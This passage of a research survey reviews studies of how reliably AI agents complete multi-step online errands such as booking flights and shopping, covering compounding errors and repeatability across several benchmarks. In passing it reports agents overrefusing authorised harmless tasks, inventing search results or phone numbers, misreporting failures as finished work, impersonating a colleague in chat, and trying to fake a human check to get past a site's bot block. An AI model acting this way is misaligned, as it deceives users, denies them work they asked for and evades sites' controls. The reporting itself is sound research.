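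Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because we can use them to check whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or occur at random. Zhao mentions a concurrent, anonymous analysis of METR's repeated runs that corrected for the mix of task difficulties and got values of k above 1, meaning that the risk of failure rises during a task. A weakness of that correction is that it assumes the spread of difficulty is the same for long tasks as for short ones.

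Zhao's experiments suggest that a model's accuracy on each step can depend on the length of the whole task. Two open models worked on a shorter and a longer version of an artificial task, both beginning with the same steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those shared steps in the longer version. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists in the prompt. An agent might therefore do worse on the first item of a 24-item shopping list than on the first item of a five-item list, although nobody has tested that on groceries.

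### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues studied whether an agent's own errors make it worse, using a simple task that requires no planning or knowledge. The prompt lists common words, each with a number. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the success rate of the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

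To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. Even with a perfect record, models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy to some extent. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models became. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches models to continue text in the most likely way, and after a string of mistakes that may be another mistake. The effect persisted in larger models.

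Letting the models reason before answering largely fixed self-conditioning. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to carry out even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. GPT-5's result implies a per-step error rate of a few hundredths of a percent at most. That is close to what the flight requires, though adding up numbers from a list is much easier than reading an airline's baggage rules. So self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for agents built on reasoning models than the first experiment suggests.

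Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a steeper decline. Nine models worked on four artificial tasks across 10,664 runs. The p^N formula described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but within the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The task most like an errand required the agent to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B completed four-link chains in every run and eight-link chains in 87% of runs. At a constant hazard rate, it would have completed about 76% of 16-link chains, but it completed only 13%.

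These numbers probably overstate the danger for current agents. The models tested include old and small ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The average accuracy also includes steps taken after the first mistake. In the task of editing a string of letters, one bad edit spoils every later answer, so accuracy can fall even if the hazard rate doesn't rise. Mittal's projections to longer tasks also don't follow from the data. At the paper's average per-step reliability of 61%, a 100-step task would practically never succeed, yet Mittal projects a 24% success rate.

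Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) also concluded in *Beyond pass@1* that success falls faster than it would if steps failed independently. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing that would take a human anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours, and completed 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

The study's evidence for the faster fall comes from two of the weaker models. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks. The formula treats a long task as four short ones, so Qwen3 30B should have passed 33% of long tasks (0.758⁴), but it passed 22%. Mistral Nemo passed 12% of medium tasks, when the formula predicted 29%. But repeating the long-task calculation for all ten models mostly points to a slower decline than the formula predicts. Eight of them, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted.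 DeepSeek V3, for example, passed 85% of long tasks, when the formula predicted 74%.

### Longer tasks may also be harder

The discussion so far has mostly treated longer tasks as having more chances for mistakes. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, proposes instead that long tasks defeat agents because they are more likely to contain one very hard part. In this model, each of a task's n parts has a random difficulty. The agent's ability is the highest of m random draws from the same distribution, and a better agent gets more draws. The agent succeeds if its ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest part, which happens with probability m/(m + n).

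If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of some length, this model predicts that it will succeed a third of the time on tasks twice as long and 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the second prediction almost exactly, with 50% success on 59-minute tasks and 80% on 15-minute tasks. The model also predicts that success should fall with task length at a slope of 1 on the scale Hilton used. In METR's data, the slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13.

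Some of Khanal and colleagues' results also fit this idea. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part of a task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. If long tasks were only a series of short tasks, the two rates should have been the same.

Hilton acknowledges that agents also fail at parts that aren't the hardest, which the model leaves out. In a reply to *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Ord suggested a combination in which the agent must pass all of a series of challenges of varying difficulty. That seems right for errands. Most of a tax return is copying figures, and an agent may do that almost perfectly but misunderstand the one question about where the taxpayer lived. Improving its copying would then barely raise its success rate.

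### When failures cluster

The strongest evidence against simple compounding comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a test from the software company Postman. The agent sends requests to a simulated web service, deals with problems such as an expired login or a rejected form, and returns an answer. The test has 241 small tasks, most of which also appear in chains of up to 20. Nineteen models attempted every task and chain five times, for over 44,000 runs.

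The models succeeded on 92.9% of single tasks. If each model had failed independently on each part of a chain, at the same rate as when it did that part alone, 41.4% of runs on 20-part chains would have succeeded. In fact, 74.4% did. These figures leave out two of the eleven sets of 20-part chains, which no model ever completed, perhaps because the instructions didn't mention everything the grader checked. Including those two sets lowers the observed rate to 60.9%.

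Lenient grading explains part of the gap. The grader checks only the last part of a chain and any earlier parts that later ones depend on, so an agent can skip the others and still pass. Successful runs on the 20-part chains made a median of only 14 requests. Wan and colleagues don't separate this effect from real competence, so nobody knows how much of the 33 points would remain if the grader checked every part.

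Their other explanation is that an agent that succeeds in one part of a chain is more likely to succeed in the rest. For example, an agent that understands a service at the start tends to handle it well later. If an agent makes no mistakes on 90% of shopping sites and gets 10% of steps wrong on the others, its average accuracy is 99% per step, so the formula predicts that it will complete 67% of 40-step errands. It actually completes about 90%, because all its mistakes fall on the other 10% of sites. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) derives the general result that when steps tend to succeed together, multiplying their average reliabilities understates the chance that all of them succeed.

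Failures also cluster across repeated attempts. Across all tasks, the models' single-attempt success rates ranged from 68.5% to 89%. An agent that passes 88% of single attempts would pass all five attempts on only 53% of tasks if its failures were random. For the strongest models, however, the share of tasks passed all five times was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the single-attempt rate, because they nearly always passed the same tasks. Weaker models were more erratic, and for GPT-5.4 mini the gap was 26 points. The share of tasks a model passed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, a much wider spread than the share it passed at least once, which ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%.

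Even on long chains, most failures were of one kind. Of the 219 failed runs on the 20-part chains, leaving out the two unsolved sets, 169 had done everything correctly in the simulated service and then returned a wrong or incomplete answer. Two of the nine sets of chains produced 167 of those 169. The agent asked for clarification or reported that it was stuck in only seven of the 219. Returning a wrong answer after doing the task correctly is like booking the right flight but telling the user the wrong departure time, which is less bad than booking the wrong flight but could still make her miss her flight.

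*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model that the evidence doesn't confirm. It describes an alternative in which runs either go fine or fail badly, for reasons researchers can't yet predict. This might suit a user who orders from the same shop every week, because the agent would mostly succeed or mostly fail there, and she'd learn which within a few weeks. The flight booker uses different sites and has different needs each time, so she can learn less from earlier successes.

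### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things, and some of their results conflict less than their titles suggest.

| Study | Measure of length | What counts as success | Models | How success falls with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Minutes of human work | The final result | METR's set, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 | Roughly as p^N predicts in 2025; more slowly on long tasks in 2026 |
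| Khanal and colleagues | Minutes of human work | The final result | Ten open models | More slowly for eight models on long tasks, faster for two |
| Mittal | Steps | The exact final answer | Nine models, several old or small | Roughly as p^N predicts, sometimes faster |
| Sinha and colleagues | Steps | No mistakes at any step | Models with and without reasoning | Faster without reasoning |
| Wan and colleagues | Parts of a chain | The last part and those it depends on | 19 models, mostly from 2026 | More slowly |

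The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes might take an agent four to eight actions, while a software task of the same length takes 15 to 25. With partial credit, scores on document tasks barely declined as the tasks got longer, from 0.74 to 0.71, while scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44, so a single curve for both describes neither very well.

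The chance to recover from an error also differs. In Mittal's string-editing task, a bad edit gives no sign that anything is wrong. The web services in *APIFlow-Bench* return truthful error messages, and fixing the problem is part of the task. An online errand can involve both kinds of error, since an airline's form will reject a missing date of birth but accept a flight in the wrong month.

*APIFlow-Bench* is probably the closest to an errand, because it tests recent models on requests to other people's software that depend on one another. But its grader is more lenient than a traveller would be. An agent's success rate on long errands is probably higher than its average step accuracy suggests, by less than 33 points.

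Clustering doesn't lower the target, however. Whatever the pattern of mistakes, the chance of finishing without one is the product of each step's reliability, given that the earlier steps went well. For the flight, no more than 64 bookings in 10,000 can end with an unrepaired mistake that matters. The agent can make many mistakes within those 64 bookings, but it still has to get the other 9,936 right.

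### Where errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. The runs come from six systems in which several agents share the work, mostly on questions that require research. In the 88 runs from the larger of its two collections, that error came at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. On a 40-step errand, that would mean a mistake around step 7 and a visible failure around step 34.

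The most common error, in 42% of runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had the information it needed. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it hadn't run. Misread or overlooked information accounted for 11%. Faulty connections to tools caused 7%, and problems in outside systems caused only one failure, so better websites wouldn't have helped these agents much.

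In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged some kind of problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept relying on the same false assumption.

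In one run of another test, for example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

The collection contains only failed runs, 95 in all, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence in time to recover. Claude, an AI model, did the tracing, and no human has systematically checked its work. In the 88 runs where humans had labeled the decisive mistake, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. Almost none of the runs changed anything in an outside system, so they provide little evidence about purchases or bookings.

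The evidence still suggests that an independent judge would help more often than a retry. According to the annotations, a judge that reads what the working agents ignored could have caught the problem in 74% of the 95 runs. Restarting the agent from just before its error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a retry would have repeated it. For example, an agent that has the wrong date for the wedding would go back and choose another flight for the wrong day.

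## How often do today's agents finish everyday online errands?

The best agents finish roughly half of the everyday online tasks in researchers' tests. The groceries need a 90% success rate before it makes sense to stop checking, and the flight needs 99.4%, so agents don't look close to ready for either errand. But success varies widely with difficulty. In one browsing test, an agent completed 98% of the easy tasks and 11% of the hard ones. Some failures also have little to do with the agent, because a website blocked it or the user never said what she wanted.

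By April 2026, the best models were nearing the maximum score on short, single-site tasks, according to *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have had to replace the older tests. One, described in Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web*, sent agents to 136 popular live websites for clothes, food, housing and transport. HAL has stopped adding new models to its results.

### Finding, comparing and planning

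*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on the part of an errand that comes before the purchase. Its 77 tasks include finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking and recommending one to three studios to rent within a monthly budget. The agent searches the live web and gives the user a recommendation, a plan or a file to act on.

Each task lists an average of 7.6 conditions, which many different answers could meet. Software checks the arithmetic and format, and an AI model compares the agent's claims with the web pages the agent cites. The same model then scores each part of the work from 1 to 5. A task passes if the weighted average is at least 4.25 (85%) and no part scores below 3. The AI grader agreed with two human graders about as well as they agreed with each other.

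Huang and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model, harness and effort setting, and 32.30% of the 1,771 runs passed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each passed 49.35%.

| Type of task | Tasks | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Best score by any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking something up | 16 | 50% | 44% | 56% |
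| Comparing options | 25 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Planning | 12 | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| Analysis | 11 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Making a document or tool | 13 | 69% | 69% | 77% |

Each type has so few tasks that one more success raises a score by four to nine points, and many of the gaps between models could therefore be luck. Comparing options is the type closest to shopping, and no agent passed even half of those tasks.

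Models finish more tasks when given more time to reason. GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of tasks at its lowest effort setting and 45.45% at its highest, although the score dipped slightly twice in between. The average run time rose from two minutes to almost nine, and the cost rose fivefold. Seven extra minutes hardly matter for an errand that runs while the user does something else, so the higher score is probably the fairer measure.

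The harness seems to matter too. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of tasks at high effort in OpenAI's Codex harness and 12.99% at medium effort in another harness, Qwen Code. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness, but the effort setting also differed. GPT-6 Sol, run at medium effort in both, passed slightly more tasks in Qwen Code (32.47%) than in Codex (28.57%).

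An agent can fail a task in this test without failing the errand. The pass mark is 85%. Opus 5.5 would pass 86% of the tasks if the mark were 75%, and 12% if it were 95%. In a group of four high-scoring configurations, 57% of the parts lost at least one point, but most of those lost only one. An agent can also pass with errors. A price that the cited page doesn't support lowers the score but doesn't automatically fail the task, even though the price could be what matters to someone on a tight budget.

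Research errors account for about half of the deductions in those four configurations. Most often, the agent claimed more than its source supported. For example, Opus 5.5 advised a bookstore to reward customers for referrals with anything from a shoutout to store credit, but the page it cited mentioned only the shoutout. That error is harmless, but others would spoil an errand. One of the cheaper agents put a conference in Nashville while citing a page that listed it in Seattle. When asked to compare offers for a sneaker across several shops, Claude Haiku 5.5 returned five offers from the same retailer.

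Agents do much worse on longer tasks. *Odysseys* contains 200 of these. For 90 of them, Jang and colleagues asked people in the US and UK to label the tasks in their own browsing histories, then had GPT-5.4 join related ones into longer tasks. The researchers wrote another 30 based on their own needs, and GPT-5.4 generated the other 80, which people reviewed.

The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement in 44.5% of the tasks. It did so in 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. An easy task might involve finding a recipe for Brussels sprouts, checking whether a shop has a certain pot in light green, and finding a video about installing a dishwasher part. One hard task was to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each. Weekly grocery shopping is surely closer in difficulty to the easy task than to the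 baseball trip.

Opus most often failed by gathering information until it ran out of actions, without writing anything to submit. It reached the 100-action limit in 39% of tasks, and finished many more tasks when Jang and colleagues doubled the limit. GPT-5.4 was more likely to write a detailed, correct plan and then stop. Users can at least notice both problems easily, because they get nothing.

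### Answers that go out of date

Few everyday errands have stable answers. If a test records the cheapest nonstop flight to Denver and another airline is cheaper a week later, an agent that finds the better fare gets marked wrong. Test designers have often avoided this problem by choosing questions whose answers don't change. EverydayBench instead specifies the conditions an answer must meet, without fixing the answer itself, and the grader reads the cited pages as they stand on the day of grading.

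Huang and colleagues measured how fast answers become outdated by grading one finished set of answers to all 77 tasks three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Prices, review counts and availability had changed in the meantime. When three agents redid the tasks after 30 days, their scores showed no such decline.

An agent can search perfectly and still buy the wrong thing if it waits too long. If it finds a fare on Monday and the user approves it on Thursday, the agent needs to check the price again before paying. An unsupervised agent has a small advantage here because it can buy as soon as it has checked.

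### Going through with the purchase

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without anyone having to pay for what they order. Its 153 tasks run on 144 live websites and include ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs. A person first completes each task, and the researchers note the exact message the browser sends when the person clicks the final button, such as "Place order". When an agent's browser sends a matching message, the test software copies and blocks it. Everything before that click happens on the real site. The copy shows what the agent would have submitted, and an AI grader compares the agent's run with the person's.

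Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, the most of the eight models. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model completed. Sonnet completed six of the eight social tasks and about 62% of the 16 shopping tasks, but only a third of the 21 daily-life tasks and none of the eight job applications. It also completed two or three of the 13 travel tasks (the paper's tables disagree on the number).

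The researchers looked closely at 26 of Sonnet's failures, some of which had more than one cause:

| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| The site blocked the agent as a bot | 8 |
| The agent stopped before the final click | 7 |
| It got stuck logging in or signing up | 5 |
| It chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| It repeated the same actions until time ran out | 3 |
| It made up information, such as a phone number | 2 |

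Zhang and colleagues describe the early stops as hesitation. In one case, Sonnet put a cleanser and a serum in a shopping basket, went to the checkout and was halfway through typing the street address when the run ended.

The test itself may have caused the failure in the cleanser run. According to Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench*, a copy of the project's documentation, the blocking software shuts the agent down as soon as it catches a matching message. In this run, it caught a message that the checkout page had sent automatically, with the address still blank. If the software then shut the agent down, Sonnet could not have finished. A DoorDash order may have ended the same way. The grader also objected that the DoorDash agent chose a 20-piece box of chicken nuggets over two boxes of ten, although the printed task asks for 20 pieces. So the 33.3% figure is probably a little too low.

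Other agents gave up for no good reason. Every model received instructions that the user had authorised all its browser actions, from logging in to making reservations, and that it shouldn't ask for confirmation. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents still refused harmless tasks on safety grounds, but don't say how often. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs by itself, and its median run had four browser actions. On a car insurance quote form, it quit without doing anything, while Qwen 3.5 worked through about forty screens and submitted the form.

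These scores were much higher in a different harness, Hermes. Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.9% of the same 153 tasks, up from 33.3% in the original harness, and GPT-5.4 completed 25.5%, up from 6.5%. Opus 4.6 did best, with 61.4%. These are the newest scores available for the original tasks, but they date from mid-2026 and predate the models that lead EverydayBench.

TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* describes a second version of the test, with 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms and more sites that require a login. Software first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final message, and then an AI model judges whether its contents match the request. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results Ecosyste.ms lists. It sent the right kind of message in 54.6% of tasks, and in 44.6% of tasks nothing in the message contradicted the request. Only 24.6% of tasks passed a stricter rule that counts anything ambiguous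 as a failure.

Those percentages suggest how often an unchecked agent would make a mistake that nobody notices. Opus 4.7 got as far as submitting something in 71 tasks, and even the lenient judge rejected 13 of those, so about 18% of the orders, bookings and forms it submitted would have been wrong. In the other 59 tasks, it never got that far. Those failures do the user much less harm, provided the agent reports them.

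Some of the second version's scores may be unreliable. TIGER-Lab's results page lists one pair of scores under a model called Owl Alpha, while the project's documentation lists the same pair under GLM-5.1 in a different harness. GLM-5.1 also scored 0 out of 130 in the original harness but 34.6% in Hermes, which looks more like a broken setup than a fair comparison.

### Websites that turn agents away

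Many websites try to block automated visitors, which have long included bots run by spammers and ticket touts. An agent buying shampoo for its user looks much the same to these sites. In ClawBench, agents left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 for people, and never moved a mouse across the page.

When the model GLM-5 tried to apply for an apartment on the property site Zillow, the site asked it to press and hold a button to prove it was human. GLM-5 tried holding the button and then faking the touch in code, but neither worked. It correctly identified the check as a block on bots, went to another rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and stopped. Instacart, Indeed and several other sites blocked agents in similar ways.

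If bot checks caused the same share of all Sonnet's failures as in the sample of 26, and Sonnet would otherwise have completed every task they blocked, removing them would raise its score in the original harness from 33% to about 54%. Even with this generous assumption, it would fail almost half the time for other reasons.

A real user's agent may have an easier time than an agent in ClawBench, where every run starts with an empty browser and a new email address, so the agent often has to create an account. A user who already shops at a site can let the agent use her account and saved address, which avoids much of the trouble of signing up and may make the agent look less suspicious. But an existing account won't help if the shop refuses agents altogether, as Amazon did with Muse.

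### Wishes the agent has to guess

Test instructions are much more precise than ordinary requests. The tasks in *Odysseys* average 272 words, far more than most people would write to order dinner. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how agents perform when requests are worded more like those of real people. They took 74 tasks from two existing tests. About half involve finding information on live websites, and the rest involve actions such as sending an email or ordering food on replicas of real sites.

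An AI model then played 44 different users, including retired people, students, experts and managers in a hurry. It rewrote each task in that user's words and answered the agent's questions in character. The agent saw only the conversation. Nine models attempted every task five times, once with the original wording and once for each of four simulated users.

The agents met 68.9% of the requirements on average with the original wording and 44.1% with the users' wording. Every model's score fell, by between 28% and 45%. The agents met 50.4% of the requirements for experts and 40.2% for older users, who left more unsaid.

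Li and colleagues sorted the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the same model's run with the original wording:

- In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but got some of it wrong.
- In 17.1%, the only requirements it missed were ones the user had never mentioned.
- In 11.2%, the agent stopped before the last step because the user had asked to see a draft or finish the job herself. The grader counted this as a failure.
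- In 9.7%, it stopped early without being asked.
- In 2.1%, it ignored something the user had said.

Li and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from agents mishandling what they have heard, but this may attribute too much of it to the agents. In each of these runs, the same model had done better with precise instructions, so the looser wording probably caused some of the errors. Chance must have caused others, since each model attempted each version only once.

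When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, the share of requirements it met for these users fell slightly, from 43.4% to 42.1%. Showing it the user's profile also made little difference. The problem may be that agents ask about the wrong things. Only 24% of the 609 questions they asked in the main experiment concerned something the user had left out.

Users weren't always happy when the agent met every requirement. They gave the top rating to 62.7% of such runs, compared with 84.1% when the request used the original wording. They were also often pleased with failures. In tasks that required an action, users initially believed that 56% of the failed runs had succeeded, but this fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. Some of these were the requested stops, which were arguably successes. But in 26% of the lower-scoring action runs, the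 agent's final message didn't match what it had done, and someone who read only that message couldn't have known.

An AI model played all these users, so the exact percentages may not hold for real people. The direction is still believable, because real people leave out details too. A woman who asks for a flight "for the wedding" hasn't said when the ceremony starts, whether she is checking a suitcase or whether she minds a layover in Chicago.

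### Which of these failures would a better model fix?

A single score combines failures caused by the agent's own mistakes, by obstacles that websites put up, and by wishes the user expressed badly or not at all. Better models should fix most of the agent's mistakes, such as wrong dates, wrong product sizes and endless loops. In EverydayBench, the older GPT-5.5 passed 22% of tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 49% with the same harness and effort setting. The cheaper agents failed to produce a usable file in 7.1% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the four high-scoring configurations.

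Progress with websites that block agents depends more on shops agreeing to admit them, and on some way for an agent to prove whom it's working for, than on better models. A more capable model might get past more bot checks, but sites can make their checks harder, and a user may not want her agent to evade a shop's ban. A better model could at least recognise the obstacle quickly and report it, which would have been more useful than going to another rental site, as GLM-5 did.

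Unstated wishes fall somewhere in between. One EverydayBench user wants to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out to holidaymakers. She asks for a quick look at the market. GPT-6 Sol, even at its highest effort, noted that the property must be legally eligible but never checked whether local rules allow such rentals. A good human assistant would have checked, and a better model probably will too. Missing such needs accounted for about 29% of the deductions in the four high-scoring configurations. In more than half of those cases, the agent had found the missing point in its research but left it out of the result or buried it.

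Even a very intelligent agent won't know that its user hates early flights if she has never mentioned it. It has to remember her earlier choices or ask a good question. This is another reason to expect agents to become reliable at grocery shopping first, since last week's order already records most of what she wants.

### Are real errands easier or harder than the tests?

These tests probably make agents look worse than they are. Researchers choose hard tasks because easy ones don't show which models are better, and they often run the models in mediocre harnesses. Sonnet 4.6 completed 36 more ClawBench tasks when only its harness changed, and Opus 4.6 failed only one of the 45 easy tasks in *Odysseys*. Reordering the same groceries from the same shop is easier than most of the tasks in these tests.

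But the researchers also removed many of the things that make real errands difficult.

| Test | How a task ends | What the researchers left out |
|---|---|---|
| EverydayBench | A recommendation, plan or file | Runs that timed out or crashed, which they repeated until one finished |
| ClawBench | The final click, blocked | Compulsory phone codes, government ID checks, paid subscriptions, and real payments they couldn't safely block |
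| Odysseys | Information found, often with pages left open | Most tasks that need a login, and purchases |
| PersonaCUABench | An answer, or an action on a replica site | Sites that block automated visitors |

A code sent to the user's phone is mostly a nuisance, because the user has to be available to read it out. Real payments matter more, because ClawBench blocks the final click and so misses failures that come after it, such as a frozen payment page or a duplicate purchase.

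Which side is right depends on the errand. For a repeat order from an existing account at a shop that accepts agents, the true success rate is probably well above 55% and could be above 90%. For a first booking on an unfamiliar airline's site, it could easily be lower than the rate measured in tests.

None of the four tests can confirm the optimistic guess, because none includes enough attempts at one kind of simple errand. Getting 44 out of 45 easy tasks right is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 88% to 99.9%, a range that includes agents too unreliable to order groceries unsupervised and agents reliable enough to book the flight. To show with 95% confidence that an agent meets the 90% needed for groceries, it would have to complete 29 orders in a row without a mistake. For the flight, it would take nearly 500 bookings, with real payments and no human help.

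## If an agent succeeds once, will it succeed again, and does it know when it has failed?

On routine customer-service tasks, a good model that succeeds once has about a 90% chance of succeeding the next two times as well. On harder tasks, the chance can be well under half. Agents are worse at telling users which results to doubt. In one test built on everyday apps, they reported three-quarters of their failures as finished work, so users can't yet rely on an agent's report alone to decide what to check.

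### Every time, or at least once

Researchers score repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and each attempt is independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts, to τ-bench, a 2024 test in which the agent plays a customer-service representative. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. It succeeds at least once in three attempts 97% of the time (pass@k), but all three times only 34% of the time (pass^k). Pass@k is the right measure for someone who can pick the best of three drafts, but a traveller choosing among three plane tickets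 would have to pay for all of them.

A test's success rate averages the agent's chance of success on each task, so two agents with the same rate can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose a woman gives an agent with a 90% success rate the same ten errands every week.

| | Every errand works nine times in ten | Nine errands always work, one never does |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
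| Chance that an errand works at least once in ten weeks | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Chance that an errand works in all ten weeks | 35% | 90% |

If a user gives an agent the same ten errands every week and each has a 90% chance of success, about one will fail each week. It could be any of them, so she has to keep checking all ten. If instead the same errand always fails and the other nine always succeed, she can identify it by checking all ten for three weeks. An agent that failed each errand 10% of the time at random would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing one errand all three times and the others never. She can then do that errand herself and leave the other nine to the agent, at least until a shop redesigns its site or she wants something different.

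### How often does a success repeat?

A model can have a higher overall success rate than another and still be less consistent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 58%. But GPT-5.4 completed only 128 tasks in all 20 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra completed 231. GPT-5.4 succeeded only sometimes on another 334 tasks, compared with 129 for GPT-6 Astra.

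So if GPT-5.4 has just completed one of these tasks, there is a 39% chance that the task is one it completed in all 20 attempts. For GPT-6 Astra, the chance is 78%, which therefore makes it easier to delegate to despite its lower average. Kimi K3 was even less consistent than GPT-5.4. It completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but only 18% in all 20 attempts (its pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%.

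Customer-service tests give similar figures, though with fewer attempts per task. Khanal and colleagues cite the original 2024 result for GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, and *GRADUS* (2026) has results for newer models on the test's successor, τ²-bench. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) adds customers who are angry, anxious or disappointed. In Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), a bank's agent has to search 698 documents for the right policy. Dividing pass^k by the success rate gives the chance that an agent that succeeds once will also succeed on all the other attempts.

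| Test | Model | Success rate | All attempts succeed | After one success, the rest succeed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (of 8) | 41% |
| Airline, retail and telecom | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (of 3) | 91% |
| Airline, retail and telecom | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 76% (of 3) | 88% |
| Emotional customers | GLM-5.3 | 78.6% | 66.5% (of 3) | 85% |
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (of 4) | 36% |
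| Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (of 4) | 55% |

All these models get the same result on repeated attempts at a task more often than they would if their failures were random. If GPT-4o's failures had been random, it would have passed only 2% of the retail tasks eight times in a row. The strongest models in *APIFlow-Bench* were steadier still, with five-out-of-five scores close to their average scores. Banking scores have risen since, and Artificial Analysis puts the best at 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, but that score is for single attempts.

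These agents work for the company, while a personal agent works for the customer. But both have to follow rules, change bookings and handle money, so the results probably carry over to some extent. The results also depend on which model plays the customer. GLM-5.3's 66.5% comes from runs in which a related model, GLM-5.2, played that role. When Singh and colleagues used a Qwen model instead, GLM-5.3 passed only 31.7% of tasks all three times. An errand that works reliably for one user may not work for another who explains it differently.

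An agent can also pass a similar number of cases in each run without passing the same ones. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, Claude Opus 5 fully passed 24, 26 and 24 of 47 cases in three runs. It passed 35 different cases at least once, so it passed at most 19 in all three.

Newer models aren't always more consistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked at recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, and ran each task five times. Of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 passes, 21 moved to a different score band, compared with 13 of 47 for Claude Opus 5.5.

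When an agent repeats a task, the difference between runs is often a detail. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that agents given an identical request usually chose the same tools in the same order (a similarity score of 0.87 out of 1) but varied more in what they entered into them (0.69). On the flight errand, an agent might usually open the same airline's site but sometimes type a different date.

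### Four parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats repeatability as only one part of reliability. The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from a second benchmark, τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times, with the deliberate randomness in its output switched off where possible.

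The study borrows its four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated attempts end the same way, take similar actions and use similar amounts of computing. For outcomes, a task with success rate p scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.
- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers made tools fail at random, changed the format of data, and reworded requests with typos and abbreviations.
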